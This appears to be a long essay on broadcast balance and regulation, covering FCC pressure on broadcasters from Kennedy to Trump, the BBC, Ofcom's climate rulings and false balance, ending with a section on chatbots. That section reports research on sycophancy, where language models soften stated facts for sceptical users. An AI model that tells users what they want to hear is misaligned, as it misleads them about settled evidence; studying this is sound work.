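Politicians were tempted to use broadcast regulation against their critics even before the fairness doctrine. Most newspapers opposed Franklin Roosevelt, and he worried that they were buying up radio stations. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, recount that he pressed the FCC's chairman to hold hearings on newspaper ownership of stations. The hearings opened in 1941, lasted 17 days and did not lead to a ban. Meanwhile, the FCC stopped giving newspapers licences for FM stations and left their applications undecided for another two and a half years.

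The 1960s campaign, which Matzko reconstructed from archives, went further. By then about a dozen right-wing broadcasters had programmes on a hundred or more stations, many of them small and short of money. In 1963 the broadcasters were attacking the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which President Kennedy wanted the Senate to approve. Kennedy appointed a new FCC chairman, E. William Henry, and told him it was important "that stations be kept fair". Two months later Henry signalled that the FCC would consider listeners' fairness complaints when licences came up for renewal.

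The White House secretly organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which demanded time to reply and threatened stations with complaints. A station in Cullman, Alabama, offered the committee time only if it paid. The FCC responded with the Cullman ruling on free replies. The ruling was reasonable in itself, but a government front group had brought the case.

In the 1964 election, the Democratic National Committee used the same threat against stations whose hosts supported Barry Goldwater. Samples and Matzko credit the threat with winning Lyndon Johnson's campaign some 1,700 free broadcasts in the final weeks. Fred Friendly reported in the 1970s that the committee had also helped Fred Cook, the writer who won a free reply in *Red Lion*, with his work on right-wing radio. The Supreme Court's opinion treats Cook simply as the target of a preacher's attack.

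The evidence of intent is strong, but the effect is harder to measure. Samples and Matzko write that the administration pushed hundreds of stations into dropping conservative programmes, but tax officials were auditing conservative broadcasters in the same years, so complaints were not the only pressure. Their claim that the FCC enforced its stricter fairness rules only against stations with conservative programmes goes too far, since in 1967 the FCC applied the fairness doctrine to cigarette commercials on WCBS-TV.

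Many of the complaints were probably valid, because a station that aired only attacks on the treaty did owe its listeners the other view. The abuse was in choosing targets by their politics and hiding who was complaining.

### Nixon and the networks

In October 1969, during large protests against the Vietnam War, Nixon told his staff 21 times to do something about network coverage he thought unfair. An aide, Jeb Magruder, considered this approach too scattered. He proposed monitoring broadcasts and sending official complaints to the FCC, whose new chairman, Dean Burch, had once run the Republican National Committee. Magruder's model was the Kennedy administration, which he said had "no qualms" about using its power.

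Nixon's staff found that they seldom needed the FCC to act. Another aide, Charles Colson, met the network heads and reported that they were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". CBS told him that every administration had asked for better coverage and that this one had been slower to complain than its predecessors. Colson had reason to exaggerate his success, so his reports are better evidence of what the White House was trying to do than of what the networks changed.

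After the 1972 election Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House telecommunications office, offered stations longer licences that rivals would find harder to challenge. In return, local managers would have to answer for bias in the network programmes they carried. Newspapers and NBC's president attacked the plan, and the administration dropped it.

Nixon had also predicted, on one of his own tapes, that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. The paper, which was then investigating Watergate, needed no licence to publish, but its owner needed licences for its television stations. Groups that included some of Nixon's associates soon challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations, and the company kept them only after an expensive fight.

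### WLBT and the viewers who won

WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, served an area where about 45% of the people were Black, and its managers supported segregation. In 1955 it cut off a network interview with the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and showed viewers a sign blaming cable trouble.

In March 1964 Everett Parker, a minister who ran the United Church of Christ's communications office, had volunteers record a week of WLBT's programmes. The church and two local civil rights leaders then asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. The FCC replied that viewers had no right to take part in the renewal decision. Until then it had heard only parties with a tangible stake, such as a competitor losing money or a station suffering interference. It renewed the licence for one year and told WLBT to behave better.

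In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the D.C. Circuit held that responsible representatives of the audience could challenge a licence renewal. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence again. In June 1969, less than two weeks after *Red Lion*, the same court ordered the FCC to open the licence to new applicants. Judge Warren Burger wrote that the FCC had at best tolerated the viewers and at worst been hostile to them.

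The viewers had no power over the FCC, gave their own names and brought recordings. The station had excluded almost half its audience, so the imbalance was clear without timing its broadcasts. The FCC still ruled against the viewers twice, and they won only because a court overruled it both times. A right to complain would not have been enough by itself, since Kennedy's White House had also used complainants.

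### The news distortion policy returns

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the fairness doctrine no longer existed. His FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, relied instead on the news distortion policy, which bars stations from deliberately falsifying or slanting the news but does not require balance. Traditionally, the FCC demanded evidence of intent from outside the broadcast, because it did not want to judge editing by its results, and it seldom found a breach.

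Days before Trump's inauguration, the outgoing FCC chairwoman dismissed four politically charged filings. Carr's FCC revived three of them but not the fourth, which was against a Fox station. One of the three accused CBS of distortion because *60 Minutes* and another programme had used different parts of an answer by Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. Another accused ABC of favouring her when it moderated a debate. The third was an equal time complaint about her appearance on NBC's *Saturday Night Live*, although NBC had given Trump time afterwards (Terry and Ugland, 2026, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*).

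CBS gave the FCC its transcript, which showed that both clips came from the same answer. Airing different parts of an answer is ordinary editing unless other evidence proves an intent to deceive. In July 2025 CBS's owner, Paramount, paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit by Trump over the interview, and about three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's sale. The timing does not prove that the settlement secured the approval, but it shows why a company with a merger pending would not want an open complaint, however weak. The FCC does not appear to have announced a finding of distortion against either network.

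In September 2025 the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel joked about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, warned that the agency could settle the matter with ABC "the easy way or the hard way". The network suspended Kimmel the same day and brought him back within a week. In March 2026, according to Terry and Ugland, Carr threatened the licences of broadcasters that aired false coverage of the war in Iran.

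### Talk shows and the equal time rule

On 21 January 2026 Carr's staff turned to the equal time rule. The rule exempts genuine news interviews, and for decades the FCC had applied that exemption broadly. According to Mondaq, it exempted parts of the daytime show *Donahue*, and its staff did the same for *Jerry Springer*, *Politically Incorrect* and Howard Stern's radio programme. In 2006 the FCC also exempted the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*, and producers of other talk shows assumed that their shows were exempt too.

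In January, the FCC (2026) told broadcasters not to assume that their talk shows were exempt from the equal-time rule. It said each exemption ruling covers only the programme that requested it. To qualify, a show must be regularly scheduled, the broadcaster or an independent producer must control it, and its producers must choose guests for their newsworthiness rather than for "partisan purposes". The FCC had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime television talk show would qualify, and it invited broadcasters to apply for rulings.

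This is a defensible reading of earlier rulings, since the Leno decision did concern one programme. The FCC's account of the history is less defensible. It described that decision as the first to exempt a late-night talk show, but its staff had already exempted *Politically Incorrect*, which ABC broadcast after its late news.

Early in February James Talarico, the Texas Democrat whose interview Colbert could not broadcast later that month, appeared on *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show. The FCC opened an inquiry. Carr said Disney, ABC's owner, faced "an uphill climb" in calling the show a news programme, given its usual guests (BizPac Review, 2026).

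ABC and its Houston station petitioned the FCC on 7 May to declare *The View* exempt from the equal time law. They relied on a 2002 letter in which FCC staff had treated the show as a news interview programme. ABC later complained that the FCC had compelled it to ask for a ruling it did not want, according to Talkers' *ABC Responds to FCC About its Targeting "The View"* (2026). The FCC (2026) then asked the public whether the show chose guests for their news value or to help particular candidates. It also asked whether the law was constitutional, because ABC had argued that it might not be.

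By July, the FCC had received more than 77,000 comments, most of them supporting ABC, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). These comments are poor evidence of public opinion because ABC had urged its viewers on air to write in. As of early December 2026, the FCC had not announced a decision on the petition.

An FCC inquiry alone may be enough to change what a broadcaster airs. Tani (2026) found in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. Viewers therefore saw fewer candidates of any party, under a rule that Congress had amended so that they would see more.

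### Does the guest list prove the FCC's case?

Guest counts by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, look bad for ABC. The group counted nearly 60 active politicians on *The View* and three late-night shows in 2025, and all but one were Democrats, Fox News reported. On *The View* alone, it counted 128 liberal guests and two conservatives that year. For the season that ended in July 2026, it counted 87 liberals and five conservatives, according to The Daily Wire.

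ABC answered that guest lists omit people who decline invitations. NewsBusters' *The New York Times Backs 'The View' Against the FCC* recounts that the network had invited JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and other Trump allies over two seasons, and that all had declined. Vance has since appeared. The counts also include celebrities, though the Center says it counts only those who talk about politics.

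Refusals explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. A British regulator would want to know how the show had covered the missing side, and its hosts' frequent criticism of Trump would not help its case. The equal time rule, though, helps only rivals for the same office. When Talarico appeared, he was still competing for the Democratic nomination, so the obvious person to claim time was Jasmine Crockett, his rival for it. A tally of guests by party is evidence about the producers' motives, but the rule does nothing to correct a show's preference for one party.

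The FCC's treatment of radio is harder to justify. The equal time rule also covers radio stations, and conservatives dominate political talk radio, but the FCC addressed its notice only to television. *FCC's selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (NewscastStudio, 2026) suggests Carr's explanation was that radio stations had no comparable ruling to misread. Stern's exemption contradicts that. And if a ruling protects only the programme that obtained it, a radio host who never asked for one has no more protection than *The View*.

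*Equal Time, Unequal Enforcement* (2026), by Public Knowledge, which campaigns on communications policy, presents the omission as part of a drive against Trump's critics. ABC's warning that talk radio could be next was shrewder. A Democratic chairman could reissue the January notice for radio instead of television and send it to every conservative host who interviews candidates.

### ABC's licences and the warning about polls

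In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC to apply early to renew the licences of the eight stations it owns. CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* reported that the licences had two to five years left. The FCC's official reason was that it could not get documents it needed to investigate ABC's diversity practices, which had nothing to do with impartiality.

Carr made that reason harder to believe in July, when he said the review would also consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by Trump (Rowe, 2026, *Carr says ABC decision to not broadcast Trump speech will factor in*). Disney and ABC sued in August.

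On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the FCC's review with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found that ABC would probably prove the review was retaliation for its speech, including Kimmel's jokes, remarks on *The View* and the 2024 debate. The FCC had not taken away a licence or held a hearing, but AliKhan reasoned that the danger of losing a licence was enough "to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" (quoted in Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026). The order did not decide whether *The View* is exempt from the equal time rule.

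A month earlier, shortly before the midterm elections, Carr wrote on X that there had been a surge in fake polls and in "Suppression Polls" meant to discourage voters. He warned stations that airing them could amount to news distortion or a broadcast hoax (Hearn, 2026, *FCC's Carr Warns Broadcasters About Airing Fake Polls*). He had some cause, since an outfit called Wedgewood Polls had put out fabricated results for races across the country (Rowe, 2026, *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*).

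The rules Carr cited don't fit fake polls well. The hoax rule covers reports of a crime or catastrophe that a station knows are false and that cause substantial harm, and a poll is neither a crime nor a catastrophe. Distortion has to be deliberate, so a newsroom fooled by a fake pollster has not committed it. Keys (2026), in *FCC's Carr engages in election interference with baseless threat about polls*, pointed out that stations may report polls they believe to be real. Carr's post was advice, not a ruling, so stations could not appeal it, but it could still lead a cautious news director to skip a genuine poll that showed the president's party losing.

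### The BBC's charter, its money and its board

British ministers can pressure the BBC without threatening its licence to broadcast. Its royal charter expires at the end of 2027, and the government writes the next one. Ministers also set the fee that households pay and choose the chairman and some other board members.

Government influence over the BBC has mattered under both main British parties. In 2004, under Labour, the BBC's chairman and its director-general (its chief executive) resigned after a government-commissioned inquiry condemned a BBC report about the case for invading Iraq. In 2022 a Conservative government froze the BBC's licence fee for two years while prices were rising fast. A year later Richard Sharp, a Conservative donor whom the same government had made BBC chairman, resigned because he had failed to disclose his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson when Johnson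 was prime minister.

The crisis of November 2025 began with the BBC's own mistake. A week before the 2024 American election, its programme *Panorama* had shown a 12-second clip of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, the day his supporters stormed the Capitol. The clip joined remarks he had made nearly 55 minutes apart, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026), and made him seem to urge violence directly. The *Daily Telegraph* published a memo in which a former BBC adviser on editorial standards had criticised the edit. The BBC apologised, and its director-general and head of news resigned.

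No regulator had ruled on the programme by then. Some of the BBC's defenders saw a political operation and pointed to Robbie Gibb, a Conservative-appointed board member who had once run Theresa May's communications. Others thought the BBC had just been slow to admit a serious error. The edit was indefensible on any view of impartiality, and there is no good public evidence that ministers forced anybody out. But losing its two most important editors just before charter negotiations gave the BBC another reason to avoid offending the people who would write the charter.

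Trump sued the BBC in a Florida court in December 2025 for $10 billion. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed a consumer protection claim but let the defamation claim proceed, without ruling on its merits. EconoTimes' *Federal Judge Keeps Trump's $5 Billion BBC Defamation Claim Alive* (2026) reported that the surviving claim is for at least $5 billion. Another judge had ordered Trump to give evidence under oath by 11 December, though the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) noted that the deadline could move.

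An official can hint at trouble over a broadcaster's licence without having to prove anything, whereas defamation law at least requires Trump to prove his case against a defendant who can question him.

### What makes a rule easy to misuse

Vague terms such as "public interest" and "distortion" are open to abuse, but so is the equal time rule, which looks much more precise. Its exemption depends on whether producers had "partisan purposes". Officials can allege such a motive against anyone who interviews a politician, and a producer can hardly disprove it. Anyone drafting a rule should therefore worry about its exceptions as much as its main clause.

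Discretion over whom to investigate does more damage because it can turn sound individual cases into a partisan campaign. Each station the Kennedy White House targeted might have deserved its complaint. A court reviewing one case sees only that station, so the bias shows up in the cases nobody brought, such as the Fox filing or the radio hosts. Regulators could make this bias easier to detect by publishing every complaint along with their reasons for pursuing or dropping it.

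Legal bills, a delayed merger and doubt about a licence also cost a broadcaster money before any ruling, and they have the chilling effect that critics of the fairness doctrine described. AliKhan's order matters because she treated the proceeding itself as an injury. But the order is most useful to companies that can afford to sue, and ABC had already faced months of pressure before she issued it.

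The last danger is a regulator that answers to one side. The president chooses the FCC's chairman, and Carr has embraced Trump's declaration that the agency is not independent, according to Ars Technica's *Trump FCC asks public to comment* (2026). The law lets one party hold up to three of the five seats, which is a majority. Henry helped Kennedy even though the agency was formally independent.

A weak or captured regulator can also serve the powerful by doing nothing. Critics allege roughly this about Ofcom and GB News. Mississippi's white political establishment sympathised with WLBT's managers, and the FCC used its vague standard and wide discretion to renew their licence twice.

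## When does balance mislead the audience?

WLBT misled its viewers by keeping one side off the air. A broadcaster can also mislead people by presenting two sides as equals when one has almost no evidence. American newspapers often did this with climate change in the 1990s, though it is now much rarer in print. Experiments suggest that such coverage makes people think experts disagree when they don't. British institutions have responded by giving views due weight and no longer treating settled facts as controversies, which works only if somebody can tell which questions are settled.

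### Three kinds of question

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. It depends on the impression the audience gets, so measuring each side's airtime cannot detect it. A documentary can follow a climate change denier for an hour and still make clear that scientists reject his claims, while a presenter can create false balance in one sentence by introducing a settled fact as a "debate".

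Equal treatment is fair for some kinds of question but not others. Suppose a government proposes that schools turn away children who have not had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

Whether the vaccine causes autism is a settled question of fact. Researchers have compared very large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link. A programme that gave both answers equal standing would misreport the evidence.

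How many more parents would vaccinate their children under the new rule is an open empirical question. Competent researchers can read the existing evidence differently, and results from one country may not hold in another. A fair programme would report the range of estimates and explain why they differ. There may be more than two serious estimates, and some may deserve more attention than others.

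People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the state should overrule parents to protect other people's children, because their values conflict. Equal treatment is often right here, since a broadcaster has no evidence for ranking one position above the other. But a broadcaster need not give half the programme to a view that almost nobody holds.

People would argue about whether schools should turn these children away, and that question mixes all three. A programme that invites one supporter and one opponent has dealt fairly with the conflict of values. But if the opponent says the vaccine causes autism, and the presenter treats this as the other side of the argument, the programme has created false balance about a fact. The presenter should correct the claim and let the rest of the opponent's case stand. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by saying that science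 requires the rule. The vaccine's safety is part of the case for the rule, but it doesn't settle how much freedom parents should have.

### Climate change in the newspapers

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) provides the best-known evidence of false balance. It sampled 636 news articles about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing, about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% included both views but stressed the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between articles that stressed doubts and articles that mentioned only the human contribution.

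In 1988 and 1989, most articles stressed the human contribution to climate change. Balanced accounts became the norm in 1990, after the issue became a political fight and a small group of sceptics began to get regular coverage.

The study probably overstates the problem in the early years. Boykoff and Boykoff compared the articles mainly with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and treated the scientific consensus as clear throughout. But the IPCC's first report said in 1990 that the warming observed so far could be largely natural, so a balanced article was much easier to defend in 1991 than in 2001.

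Boykoff and Boykoff also found that, of 367 articles about how to respond to global warming, 78% gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and compulsory. They classed this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their finding about the science, objects that they confused scientific findings with decisions about what ought to be done. The objection is right. Many scientists wanted compulsory cuts in emissions, but how much people should pay now to protect people later is partly a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority.

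Newspapers have since changed a great deal. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that mentioned the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus. Only 150, or just under 6%, gave false balance, and another 113 rejected or played down the human cause.

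The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the second included editorials and readers' letters and categorized articles slightly differently. But the drop is too large for those differences to explain. False balance appeared in 6.9% of the relevant articles in the *New York Times* and 3.9% in the *Washington Post*, the two papers that both studies sampled.

Accuracy also varied by year and by paper. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, soon after hackers published climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia. Across papers, it ranged from 97% at the *Toronto Star* to 71% at Canada's *National Post*, where articles that rejected or played down the human cause were twice as common as balanced ones. Telling journalists at the *National Post* to avoid false balance would therefore not have addressed most of its inaccurate coverage.

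McAllister told the podcast Planet Critical that newspapers now get the science right but still have a balance problem in covering climate action, where they give sceptics and people who favour delay more space than experts. Some of that may be false balance, for example if a newspaper quotes a discredited claim about the cost of wind power. But people who want slower emissions cuts because they put more weight on present jobs are taking a side in a conflict of values, and a newspaper that left them out would misreport the political argument.

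### What balanced reports do to readers

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested whether balanced articles mislead readers, which counting articles cannot show. They randomly assigned more than 300 people to read news articles that gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, gave only one side, or covered something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism. They were also more likely to think that medical experts were divided, and this belief helped to explain their uncertainty.

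Quoting one expert from each side can mislead people even when they know how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. These participants were worse at telling issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues that divided them, and were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

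Another remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. In *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022), Imundo and Rapp found that presenting two sides on climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and that such a statement helped offset the effect. This fits with Koehler's result if readers need someone to explain what the numbers mean. A reporter who quotes a dissenter should therefore say plainly how few specialists share that view.

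These experiments measured people's opinions just after they read a short text, so they don't show how long the effect lasts among people who also hear about the subject elsewhere. A British survey from the height of the panic about the MMR vaccine suggests that something similar can happen outside the laboratory. According to the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), most people felt that because the media had given both sides equal time, there must be equal evidence for both. Vaccination rates fell sharply in those years, but the survey doesn't show how much of the fall was due to balanced reports and how much to alarming ones.

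### Steve Jones and due weight

The BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, had commissioned that review from the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought that the BBC's science coverage was generally very good but that its news programmes sometimes applied impartiality too rigidly and gave fringe opinions undue attention.

One of Jones's examples was a June 2010 item on *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme, about genetically modified potatoes. A reporter interviewed a scientist beside an experimental plot. In the studio, a Friends of the Earth campaigner then made a series of claims that Jones considered wrong or misleading, and nobody there could answer her. In another example, a climate change denier spoke first, last and longest when BBC2's *Newsnight* covered an inquiry that had cleared the East Anglia climate researchers of dishonesty.

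Jones still wanted the BBC to cover arguments about science. He suggested that the potato item could have used scientists who worry about modified genes spreading to other species, or economists who disagree about whether the crops help poor farmers. Those are open questions, and these people know something about them. Physics World quotes his view that giving a place to anyone "however unqualified, who claims interest" produces false balance. Requiring expertise suits disputes about evidence, but it would be too strict for the question of whether shops should have to label modified food, since people need no scientific training to have a view on what they want to know about their food.

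The BBC had already added "due weight" to its guidelines in 2010, meaning that a view should get prominence in proportion to its evidence or support. The BBC Trust backed Jones on this and told programme-makers to distinguish well-established fact from opinion without excluding critics. It repeated both points in a 2014 follow-up, reproduced in North Coast Voices' *Excerpt from BBC Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality* (2014). The Trust said audiences should be able to tell from the programme how much weight a critical voice deserves.

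The BBC struggled to follow this advice on live radio. In February 2014 *Today* hosted a discussion between Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who disputed mainstream climate science, and Sir Brian Hoskins, a professor of meteorology. The BBC later found that the item had given the impression that their views on the science carried equal weight. In March Jones accused BBC News of ignoring his findings, as Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*.

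### What happens when Ofcom calls a matter settled

Ofcom has ruled on two broadcasts that disputed climate science. Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a 90-minute polemic, in March 2007, and *Today* aired another interview with Lawson in August 2017. In both cases, Ofcom judged the claims about science separately from the arguments about policy.

| What the broadcast disputed | Standard Ofcom applied | Result |
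|---|---|---|
| *Swindle*: whether humans cause global warming | Must not mislead so badly that it causes harm or offence | No breach |
| *Swindle*: whether climate policies hurt poor countries | Due impartiality on major matters | Breach |
| Lawson: whether temperatures and extreme weather were increasing | Due accuracy in news | Breach |
| Lawson: energy prices and subsidies | Due accuracy in news | No breach |

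Outside the news, the impartiality rules apply only to political or industrial controversies and current public policy. Ofcom's *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 114* (2008) explains that the first four of the film's five parts concerned neither. By March 2007, politicians had largely moved from arguing about what caused global warming to arguing about what to do, and no established British party disputed that humans were causing it. A small group's disagreement with a strong consensus did not make the cause a political controversy. Ofcom compared it to the link between HIV and AIDS, which people had once questioned but which was no longer politically controversial.

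Under this reasoning, broadcasters don't have to balance a programme about a settled matter, even if the programme gets it wrong. A documentary about melting glaciers need not include someone who denies that humans are warming the planet, but Channel 4 also had no duty to include mainstream scientists in a film that attacked them.

Factual errors fall under other rules, which are weak outside the news. Parliament requires due accuracy only in news. Other factual programmes break Ofcom's rule only if they mislead the audience so seriously that they are likely to cause harm or offence. Ofcom received 265 complaints about the film from the public, and a 176-page complaint from a group that included scientists. It examined four sample issues and said it was not a fact-finding tribunal. Channel 4 admitted that the film had the wrong dates on a temperature graph and the wrong figure for carbon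 dioxide from volcanoes. Ofcom did not think these errors misled viewers enough to break the rule, partly because viewers already knew the mainstream view from other programmes and could see that the film was a polemic.

That last argument resembles RT's claim that its audience already knew the other side, which the courts later rejected. Ofcom itself rejected the argument for the film's fifth part, which said that climate policies were keeping poor countries poor. This was a major matter of public policy, and Channel 4 had included no alternative view. Ofcom found that neither the channel's other programmes nor years of general media coverage could make up for the omission.

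The group that complained thought Ofcom had contradicted itself. Ofcom Swindle Complaint's *Press and Blog Coverage*, on the group's website, points out that Ofcom described the science as controversial when it considered accuracy and as settled when it considered impartiality. Ofcom could answer that it meant scientific controversy in the first case and political controversy in the second. Even so, Channel 4 benefited both times, because Ofcom treated disagreement among scientists as a reason not to rule on the facts and agreement among politicians as a reason not to require balance.

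The people the film criticised had more success under separate rules on fairness. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom partly upheld complaints from the IPCC, which had not had an adequate chance to respond, and from a scientist who had not been warned that the film was a polemic. Channel 4 had to broadcast a summary of the fairness decisions but faced no other penalty.

*Today* had a stricter duty because it is a news programme. Its producers had invited Lawson to discuss the economics of renewable energy after Al Gore, the former American vice-president, promoted a new climate film. Lawson also said that experts had found no increase in extreme weather, and that the average world temperature had slightly declined over the past ten years. The presenter challenged the first claim by quoting Gore, but answered the second with "Well, which is an argument on both sides", and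 went back to economics.

Neither claim was correct, according to Ofcom's *Broadcast and On Demand Bulletin, Issue 351* (2018). Lawson's own think tank, the Global Warming Policy Foundation, later acknowledged that both were wrong. Ofcom held that the BBC should have foreseen that he might raise the science, prepared the presenter to answer him, and told listeners that he held a minority view. The BBC had avoided the mistake of 2014 by not pairing him with a scientist, but this also meant that nobody in the studio could correct him.

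Ofcom accepted Lawson's claims that Britain had some of the world's highest energy costs, and that it taxed fossil fuels and subsidised renewables, because the data could be read in more than one way and the presenter had put Gore's view to him. Ofcom also said that the BBC was free to choose its guests. Under this decision, a broadcaster can interview someone who is wrong about the science, as long as it separates his false claims from his arguable ones. Separating them is harder than banning him, but much fairer to people who share his views on policy.

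### Who decides, and how does a question reopen?

Ofcom looked mainly at the views of politicians and public institutions when it decided that the cause of global warming was settled. That makes sense for a rule about political controversy. But if a large party began to deny that humans cause global warming, the subject might become controversial again under the Code even though the evidence had not changed. A question could also stop being covered by the rules because every party agreed on a mistaken answer.

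Scientific agreement is a better guide to facts, but scientists can also agree too early. For much of the 20th century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the early 1980s two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, reported finding bacteria in patients' stomachs and argued that these caused ulcers. Many specialists doubted it. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed. Trials then showed that antibiotics could stop ulcers from returning. In 1994 an American expert panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

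Jones raised this case with Helen Boaden, then the BBC's director of news. He thought news organisations should have given the Australians a hearing, though he admitted this was easy to say with hindsight. He also thought they should have ignored anyone who blamed ulcers on demonic possession. Boaden replied that context could make even eccentric beliefs relevant. She had reported on the HIV epidemic in Africa, where some people's belief in witchcraft was part of the story. Jones and Boaden can both be right, because reporting that people hold a belief is different from presenting it as a serious explanation.

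An editor in 1984 could not have known that Warren and Marshall would be proved right, but could have seen that they had tissue samples and a claim that other laboratories could test. A believer in demons had neither. That evidence would have justified reporting an interesting minority theory and stating clearly that most specialists disagreed, but not presenting the profession as evenly split.

John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality for the BBC, wanted a more cautious rule. He told Jones that the BBC should not treat an argument as closed while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though it need not give them equal time. His worry is reasonable, because journalists can mistake the opinion of everyone they know for a fact. But almost every false claim has some intelligent and articulate supporters, and speaking well on the radio is not evidence of being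 right. The BBC's environment analyst told Jones that politicians, self-publicists and paid pundits were much better at arguing a case than the scientists invited to put theirs.

New evidence that other specialists can check is a better reason to reopen a question. An editor who treats a question as closed should be able to state the exact claim, who judged it settled, and on what evidence. The claim should be narrow. "Humans are the main cause of recent warming" can be closed while people still argue about how fast the world will warm, and closing it doesn't settle whether to tax petrol. Many complaints about censorship and false balance come from treating these questions as one.

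### Do chatbots give false balance?

When a user confidently states a false claim, a chatbot faces the same problem as the *Today* presenter. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A model might therefore tell a user who doubts climate science that "there are arguments on both sides".

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this by collecting 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Some questions asked for an established fact. Others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical, then measured how often the answers used phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented the two sides as comparable.

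None of the models resorted to false balance in a single exchange. On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to a strong sceptic as to a neutral user. Qwen became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Counting phrases may exaggerate the effect. A separate judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers rated the answer to the sceptic as firmer 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

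When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama became firmer in rebutting myths but less firm in stating facts, and on some facts it went from the firmest rating to the weakest. Qwen weakened the most overall. A persistent user may therefore get a vaguer answer than someone who asks once, though stating a fact less firmly is not yet false balance.

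Cheon also looked for the cause inside the models. A simple classifier that read Llama's or Qwen's internal activity could always tell whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, but with Mistral it was right only 72% of the time. Cheon concludes that Mistral kept its position because it barely registered the scepticism, which is plausible but unproven. Mistral also became more assertive over the five turns, rather than giving way under sustained pressure as one might fear.

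These models are much weaker than the chatbots most people now use, so the results may not apply to them. The test also covered only false balance and not the opposite error, false certainty, which means presenting an open question as settled. Cheon's main questions all had a well-established answer, so a model that stated everything firmly would have done well. The same model would do badly if someone asked how much a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, because an honest answer includes the disagreement among economists. A developer could easily increase false certainty while trying to remove false balance.

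Cheon did not test whether training a model to be even-handed affects either error. Such training might well cause false balance if the developer applied it to every subject. Rewarding a model for giving equally good answers to paired prompts is sensible when one user asks for the case for a higher minimum wage and another asks for the case against. But if one user asks why vaccines cause autism and another asks why they don't, equally helpful answers would mislead the first user. The developer has to separate questions of settled fact from conflicts of values before deciding which pairs deserve equal treatment, and some prompts will contain both in the same sentence.

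A developer could measure the effect of the training by testing the model before and after it on all three kinds of question. The training would have succeeded if the model became more even-handed about values while remaining firm about settled facts and uncertain about open ones. A single score for balance could hide a failure, because a model that hedged about everything might score better even though more of its answers presented the evidence on vaccines as divided.

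## How can anyone measure whether a broadcaster or a chatbot is balanced?

Researchers can measure who speaks on a programme and for how long, or how often a chatbot answers opposite political requests equally well. Judging balance from either measure requires choosing something to compare it with, and a different choice can reverse the verdict. Asking the audience does not solve this problem, because committed people on both sides tend to see the same report as hostile to them. Most leading chatbots scored well in the tests that developers published in late 2025, but the developers wrote those tests and used AI models to grade the answers.

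### Minutes and voices

The simplest method is to measure each side's airtime, as FCC staff did with stopwatches. Anyone with the recording can repeat the measurement, but it misses the presenter's tone.

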